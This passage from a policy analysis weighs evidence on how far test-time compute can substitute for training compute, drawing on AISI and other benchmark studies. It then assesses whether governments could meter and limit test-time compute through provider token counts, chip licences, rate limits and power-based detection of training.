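Counting tokens overstates the extra compute needed to replace a large model with a small one. If developers increase model size and training data by the same factor, a model trained with ten times as much compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters and uses about 3.2 times as many FLOP per token. The smaller model would need 14 times as many tokens to match the larger one, but only about 4.5 times as many FLOP.

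The token counts also seem to be totals for the whole test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each count covers one pass through them, the better-trained models used about 560 tokens per question and the others about 8,100. At the same rate, a model with three orders of magnitude less training compute would need about 1.7 million tokens per question, far more than most models can take in at once. The survey measured the tradeoff between training and test-time compute for outputs ranging from a short answer to a few pages of reasoning, while Ord's example extends it to the length of a large agent run.

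### What a flat curve means

The survey is weaker evidence about plateaus than about exchange rates, because each band contains different models. A flat curve shows that the best models using many tokens did little better than the best models using fewer, but not how any one of those models would have done with a larger budget.

A curve can also flatten because the model already answers most of the test's questions correctly. Ord notes that on many tests of reasoning, 100 times more test-time compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%. OpenAI's o1 chart shows this pattern, as do results for Anthropic's first reasoning model. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 4. If that continued, the next tenfold increase would raise the score from 80% to 94%, and the one after that would raise it to 98.5%. The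 gains would shrink from 14 points to less than 5, even though each increase multiplied the odds by the same factor.

In a real plateau, a model's score stops rising before it reaches the maximum. McFadyen and colleagues found two such plateaus on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, apparently because it lacked the skills for the later steps. The newer version of Mythos Preview stopped improving at a high average number of completed steps. Ord also mentions combinations of model, method and test for which scores level off below 80%.

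McFadyen and colleagues tested models on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models generally kept improving with more test-time compute. The test had only 12 problems, so one or two could change this pattern, but it agrees with the survey. Each plateau is specific to a model and the way it is run, and nobody has found a level that applies to all models.

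### Differences between tasks

To compare two models more directly, Ruiloba Portilla looked at how the scores of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b each changed between low and high reasoning settings. OpenAI released both open-weight models on the same day. gpt-oss-120b had nine times as much training compute, but the two need roughly the same compute per token because gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters and gpt-oss-20b has 3.6 billion.

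The larger model scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller model for the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The larger model tended to gain more on harder tests. The smaller one may have done well on easier tests because they were already within its abilities.

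The gpt-oss results suggest that test-time compute is a poor replacement for training on hard tasks, since the smaller model falls further behind as both models use more of it. Ruiloba Portilla writes at one point that the substitution works best on harder tasks, but the gpt-oss results don't support that and agree better with Snell and colleagues. The results cover only two settings per model, though, so they can't show where either model would level off.

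McFadyen and colleagues tested a much wider range of token budgets, giving six models from OpenAI and Anthropic more tokens than other evaluators usually allow. The last column below converts the average gains to points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Test | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
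| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both programming tests, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budget. For TerminalBench, this is mainly because the tested budget was only slightly larger than the usual one. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and the rate of 9 points per tenfold increase in budget is close to the rate on FrontierMath. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, had almost levelled off. Earlier in the range, extra tokens raised scores substantially on both tests, and AISI reports a rise of about 25% across the two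 when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

According to AISI, these differences arise because more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can run a program or try an attack, read the error and correct it. In a medical conversation, the model gets no feedback on whether its advice was good. A ban on hacking tools would therefore have to account for large gains from test-time compute, while a ban on bad medical advice probably wouldn't.

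These gains are also much smaller than the 30 points per tenfold increase in Ord's typical case. Ord's figure comes mostly from mathematics and puzzles, in the range where scores rise fastest with compute. The table shows averages over models that had already received large budgets, some of which had solved most of what they could. A regulator who applied the rate from one test to another could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

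### Repeated attempts and feedback

The survey leaves out repeated sampling, which Ruiloba Portilla lists as a subject for further work. The omission matters because Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, can keep rising as the number of attempts grows by four orders of magnitude. Ord's example requires only that coverage rise in this way.

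McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the same number of tokens does more in one long run or in ten shorter ones. They measured coverage:

| Test | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

McFadyen and colleagues counted a HealthBench answer as a success if it received above-median marks. By this measure, a larger compute budget in a single run barely improved performance, but splitting the budget across separate attempts improved it by 28 points. So a plateau in one long run does not rule out gains from separate attempts. But someone asking for medical advice cannot tell which of ten answers a doctor would prefer, so much of this gain would be unavailable in practice.

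Each attempt also needs enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs did better than one once the total reached about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the total had to reach at least 9 million. The newest models gained the least from splitting their tokens across several runs. Three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one, probably because they made better use of a long run.

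Models gained more from trying again when the software reported whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions within a run added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Without feedback, models usually began repeating themselves long before they used up their token budget. On TerminalBench, where they could explore a working computer, about a third of the runs without feedback used the whole budget.

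### Long runs in hacking tests

AISI has the best evidence on long agent runs. With the security company Irregular, it tested models released up to November 2025 on private hacking exercises. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular saw the same general pattern in its own tests, which counted turns instead of tokens and allowed up to 1,000. Older models improved less at large budgets than newer ones did.

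AISI also measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. In both cases, 20 times more tokens allowed tasks six or seven times longer.

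AISI's estimate of the pace of progress puts that gain in perspective. At the 2.5-million-token limit, the horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so the extra tokens were worth

2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

of better models. A government that tested at the smaller limit would have been about a year behind on what the models it already had could do.

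The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI had to extend its fitted curve beyond the tasks it had tested, the longest of which takes a person 12 hours. The exercises also suit repeated work unusually well, because the software confirms when a model has succeeded. AISI cites results from METR suggesting that gains at high budgets may not hold for all software engineering.

Even in hacking, increasing the budget eventually stops being worth the money. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success was high at small budgets, where almost every attempt failed, then fell and later rose again. Much of the extra money then went to runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or was following a useless lead. At that point, restarting is often cheaper than continuing.

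### When more reasoning lowers the score

Some models do worse when they reason for longer. Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks to elicit this, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. With more reasoning, some models paid more attention to the distractions and made more mistakes. This can also happen on ordinary tests. McFadyen and colleagues cite a report that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks at 16,000 reasoning tokens per response, and they used that figure as their own limit.

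Raising the effort setting of newer models does not always improve their results. In the standard harness for the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, but did best at maximum effort.

McFadyen and colleagues' main curves cannot show harm from extra tokens, because they score a model by its best submission so far. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most tests. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, it made no difference which submission they counted, because models that found a working solution kept it.

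These results offer little protection against misuse, because a user who finds that long reasoning makes a model worse can choose a shorter setting, and one who can check answers can keep the best one. But the results affect how regulators should test models. A single test at the largest budget could miss an ability that shows more clearly at a smaller one, so the relevant figure is the best result across all budgets up to the limit.

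Longer reasoning can also help on tasks where larger models do no better than smaller ones, or even do worse. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite experiments in which asking for step-by-step reasoning made performance on such tasks improve with size, or at least stopped it from getting worse. For these tasks there is no meaningful exchange rate between training and test-time compute, because extra training compute has little effect until the model is also allowed to reason.

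### Better models and larger budgets

Newer models often come with larger budgets, so gains from training can be mistaken for gains from the budget. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7. He assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, and plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths. The gap between this line and the older model's score at the same length shows what the new training added. Ord attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

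| Test | Points from better training | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg had credited each source with about half. They used Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off to measure the effect of training alone, although its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's correction for length improves on this, but it relies on one model and a guess about that model's origin.

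New training taught Sonnet 3.7 to make use of reasoning up to 30 times longer, so the table does not show that the older Sonnet could have gained 28 points in mathematics by writing more. Once Sonnet 3.7 existed, though, its weights were fixed and its users could choose between the short and long versions. The comparison between those versions is the one that matters for a capability limit, and the longer reasoning accounts for the whole gain between them.

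Ord also estimates from OpenAI's charts that ten times more reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times more test-time compute. For example, o3 needed roughly three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its performance on two tests. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning.

AISI's hacking results show how much a better model can do without a larger budget. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest exercises in its set, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six tests, but this improvement was less consistent. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors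 on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

For older models, a larger budget sometimes did not improve the results. The Decoder describes an experiment in which METR had models try to speed up software that people already compete to make faster. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

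Some of what looks like a gain from test-time compute only reflects larger tasks needing more compute. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. If a model spends ten times more on a task that takes a person ten times longer, it is as efficient as before. Redwood would call it inference scaling only when the model's cost rises as a share of the human cost.

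In AISI's tests, a token limit 20 times higher allowed models to do tasks that take humans seven times as long, so the limit per hour of human work rose only about threefold. By Redwood Research's definition, most of the increase went towards longer tasks. Redwood Research expects returns to stay roughly proportional up to some task length and then get worse, and it expects that length to increase as models improve. Its charts illustrate this with invented data.

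The distinction helps predict when AI will be cheaper than people. It matters less for a ban, because a test with too small a token budget misses the ability whether the extra tokens go to a longer job or to doing a job less efficiently.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Existing studies either compare different models, as Ruiloba Portilla did, or follow the same models over a limited range, as McFadyen and colleagues did. A better experiment would combine the two approaches. A developer would train four models with 10<sup>22</sup>, 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, using the same methods and kinds of data, and then teach all of them to reason at length. Testers would run each model on the same unpublished tasks, with budgets from a thousand to a billion tokens. They would try single long runs and repeated attempts, with and without a reliable checker,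 and record both FLOP and tokens.

The smallest model in this family has three orders of magnitude less training compute than the largest, the same gap as in Ord's example. If it matched the largest model's ordinary score after a 10,000-fold increase in its own test-time compute, Ord's figure would hold for that task. If its score levelled off below that, its training would have set a limit that more test-time compute could not overcome. The result would probably differ between tasks. The small model would probably come closest on tasks where a computer can check the work, and fall furthest behind on problems that need knowledge or skills it never learned.

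At MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the main training of all four models would cost about $11 million. Testing the smallest would cost much less. If it had 10 billion parameters, a billion tokens would take about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, so 100 tasks of a billion tokens each would use a fifth as much compute as its training. A government or any large AI company could afford this.

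The two gpt-oss models would allow a much cheaper first test. Their training compute differs ninefold, so at the exchange rates from GPQA Diamond, the smaller model should need about 13 to 22 times as many tokens to match the larger. Testers could raise its token budget until it caught up or stopped improving. That would check the exchange rate over one order of magnitude, but checking it over three would require the full family of models. Even then, testers would have to repeat the experiment as training methods changed, because newer models have kept improving at budgets where older ones had stopped.

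## Whether test-time compute can be counted and limited

If extra test-time compute can make a model dangerous, a government may want to limit how much each user gets. Measuring the total is fairly easy, because chips perform a known number of FLOP and providers already bill for tokens. Deciding which FLOP belong to the same task is much harder.

### What counts as one task

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to rewrite its accounting software. The agent divides the job among twenty helper agents, four of which use models from a second provider. The work stops on Friday and resumes on Monday in new sessions, using saved notes. A regulator could count this as one task, 21 tasks (one per agent) or 42 (one per session). Under Aguirre's counting rules it would be one task, because all of the work could have affected the finished software, but neither provider has a record of the whole job.

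A regulator could avoid the question by limiting something easier to identify than a task:

| Unit | What the regulator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The provider's token count | Misses work spread over many answers |
| One user | Verified identities, shared among providers | Treats a large company like one person, or needs a separate rule for it |
| One chip cluster | A register of chips and a meter | Combines the work of unrelated customers |
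| One second | The speed of the chips | Permits long, slow runs |

Providers already count the tokens in each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found that all four report tokens for each request and account for reasoning tokens separately. To convert tokens to FLOP, a regulator would also need to know the number of active parameters, which companies often keep secret, and allow for cached text, which takes less computation because the model has already processed it. Even a perfect count would not stop a user from making many separate attempts at a problem, as was done with the o3 preview.

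Providers also limit how fast each customer can use tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic's limits ranged from 30,000 input tokens a minute for its lowest tier to 10 million for a higher one. If nearly all of an agent's tokens are input, a customer could use 100 million tokens, AISI's budget for The Last Ones, in 56 hours at the lower limit and in ten minutes at the higher one. These limits help providers share capacity and prevent abuse, but a patient user could still use a dangerous number of tokens. To prevent that, a regulator would need to limit each user's total over weeks or months.

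Such an allowance works only if someone can add up a person's use across providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a companion review, describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. Providers could do this without looking at the customer's data or code. But a customer can divide the work among several providers or countries, so providers would have to share customers' identities and totals.

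A regulator needs more private information to limit test-time compute per user than per cluster, and still more to limit it per task. A meter can count a cluster's FLOP, but a per-user limit requires identity checks. For a per-task limit, someone would probably have to examine the content of a user's requests to decide which ones belong to the same task.

### Ten minutes on 16 chips

MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Together these chips supply 16 × 990 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would need two years to reach the draft's ceiling on training, even with efficient use and low-precision arithmetic. The o3 preview used an estimated 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on one ARC puzzle, which would take the same cluster

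10<sup>19</sup> FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s) ≈ 630 seconds,

or about ten minutes at full use. At a tenth of the chips' top speed, it would take less than two hours.

The cluster could also hold a large model in memory. Its H100s have 80 gigabytes each, or 1,280 gigabytes in total, and DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. So a cluster far too small for a prohibited training run can still run a capable downloadable model with a great deal of test-time compute.

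Lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters would not solve this. An unmonitored cluster could supply only about 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s if 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP were to take a full day. That is around an eighth of one H100, so the rule would cover gaming computers. Scher and colleagues would consider lowering the limit to 8 H100s, but they expect that clusters smaller than about 100 H100s may become quite difficult to find.

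### Meters, licences and speed limits

The easiest way to meter computation is to use the records cloud companies already keep. According to Ansari's hardware review, these include chip-hours, the type of chip, its network connections and its power use. The records cover rented chips but not those that a company or government runs for itself.

In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes licences that the hardware enforces. A regulator would permit a chip to perform a set amount of computation, after which its user would need a new licence. The limit could be set in time, FLOP or possibly tokens. If each licence covered only a little work, the regulator could shut down a model by withholding the next licence. Several governments could share control, for example by requiring signatures from three out of five.

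Aguirre thinks current chips already have the hardware for a first version of on-chip metering, while Ansari thinks it still needs research and development. H100s count FLOP, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. More secure designs would add thousands of tiny licence-checking circuits to each chip or put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure.

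Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take 4 more years to become common. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that, once a design existed, governments could retrofit existing chips in one or two years, provided they already knew where the chips were.

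Even a secure meter would record only a chip's total compute. AI providers process many customers' requests together on the same chips and add or remove requests at every step. Only the provider's software can divide the total among customers, so a limit per user would still depend on the provider's honesty. Inspectors could check the provider's reports by rerunning a sample of the declared work, one of the verification methods Scher and colleagues list.

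Speed limits are simpler because they don't require anyone to identify the user. A regulator could cap the FLOP/s of each chip, or configure chips to connect only to approved ones, which would limit cluster size. MIRI's draft would allow both kinds of restriction, mainly to separate training from use. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow connections can prevent training while letting people use existing models. Slow connections do little to limit test-time compute, because separate attempts at a problem need hardly any communication between chips.

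Aguirre would also require companies to report any model that runs faster than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, about the speed of 1,000 H100s. At first they could submit quarterly estimates, but eventually they would have to attach a cryptographic record of the computation to each output. A system just below the reporting threshold could do the o3 computation in about ten seconds. The reports would help a government monitor the largest operators, but would not cover everyone who could give a model a lot of test-time compute.

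### Telling use from training

Enforcing a ban on training that still permits the use of existing models requires telling the two apart, and electricity use provides one clue. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while demand for finished models rises and falls with users' daily and weekly habits.

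Training also has a faster rhythm, because the chips compute together and then exchange results, usually about once a second, and power use falls during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for tracking this rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

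Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the meter detected at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. However, the power data came from a model of a data centre, and they warn that other work with a similar rhythm would also be flagged as training.

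A second experiment used real measurements. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of AI training. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

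The detector relies on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if an operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The trial also used only one chip and a very small model. At the same false-alarm rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would affect many chips at once, but nobody has tested this at scale.

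These checks would make a limit on training easier to enforce. They would help much less with a limit on test-time compute, because a model solving a puzzle 1,024 times can use electricity in much the same way as one answering 1,024 customers. Scher and colleagues write that it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor what existing models are doing. Many companies already check for dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons, but they do this by examining the text.

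### Twenty mechanisms

Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, is the broadest review of the tools for governing models in use. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, two could be ready within two or three years, two need longer research, and one is speculative.

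The first figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because Ansari counts a mechanism as deployable if a major provider uses the underlying technology, even if the product would not meet a regulator's standards. Many of the fifteen also have nothing to do with the amount of computation, such as filters for harmful output, records of the sources an answer cites, and restrictions on an agent's tools. Only three directly count or limit use: token counts, separate accounting for reasoning and cached text, and rate limits. The one mechanism Ansari rates as speculative is measuring the energy and cost of each answer for regulatory purposes.

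Ansari also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, defined by role and resources. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against users with few resources, but only three were adequate against the most capable users. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs models itself, though three gave partial protection.

Ansari includes rate limiting among those three because even a state with its own computers would need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. This seems generous, since a state that wanted to run one dangerous task would not need that scale.

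A second person rated the readiness of only seven mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. Nobody else checked Ansari's ratings of how the mechanisms fare against adversaries. But the result for states doesn't depend much on fine judgements, because most of the mechanisms are features of commercial services that a state could avoid.

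### Few chip makers, many copies

The best argument that governments can count and limit computation is that very few companies make the necessary hardware. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Governments could therefore require meters in new chips by regulating a handful of companies.

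The meters also don't have to reveal what customers are doing, and under Aguirre's plan anyone could inspect the meters' software to confirm this. Companies already control some hardware remotely. Apple can lock a stolen phone, and IBM and Intel sell computers with extra capacity that customers pay to unlock.

Ansari compares identity checks by AI providers to those by banks, which verify their customers and report suspicious transactions under rules that more than 200 jurisdictions follow. These rules work partly because governments cooperate across borders and adjust the reporting thresholds over time.

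The comparison with banks does not apply to downloadable models, because someone who runs one at home or in a private data centre has no provider to count tokens or refuse service. Ansari expects such models to approach the abilities of the best commercial ones. Some networks also divide a request among computers in different countries, so no single operator performs the whole computation. The remaining option is to control the chips, but millions of existing chips have no secure meter, and cheaper hardware will let small clusters do more computation.

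Privacy is a problem even where a provider exists. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and finds it unresolved whether privacy laws allow enough monitoring for enforcement. Companies already hold some of this information. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days, though approved customers can opt out, and Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days for certain advanced models. Combining these records across companies and giving governments access to them would add a new harm to privacy for every customer, most of whom have nothing to do with the dangerous tasks.

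On this evidence, a government could probably limit the total computation of large, registered clusters within a few years, and large providers could limit each account's computation sooner. Limiting how much computation any person may use on one task seems infeasible without either extensive surveillance or control over even very small numbers of chips.

### A trial of the meters

A joint trial could test this judgement. Two or more providers would run a mixture of ordinary jobs and harmless stand-ins for prohibited ones, each with a budget known only to the organisers. Some jobs would be single long runs, and others would be spread across agents, sessions and providers. A separate team would try to exceed the limit without detection. The inspectors would start with only chip meters and power readings, then receive token counts, then customer identities, and finally the text of sampled requests.

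At each stage the organisers would record how accurately the inspectors estimated the computation behind each job, how many violations they caught, and how many innocent customers they flagged. The last figure matters because violations would be rare. If customers ran a million large jobs a month and ten broke the limit, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms, while the inspectors could catch at most ten real violations. The privacy objection would be much weaker if the inspectors did well with meters and token counts alone. If they succeeded only after reading requests, legislators would know how much privacy customers would have to give up for the limit to be enforced.

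The trial would also need to test what people can do outside the system. Testers would run the best downloadable model on 16 H100s for a week and see whether it could complete the prohibited task. At a realistic speed, a model with 100 billion active parameters could make about 48 attempts of 100 million tokens each in that time. If any attempt succeeded, even perfect metering by the providers could not enforce the limit.
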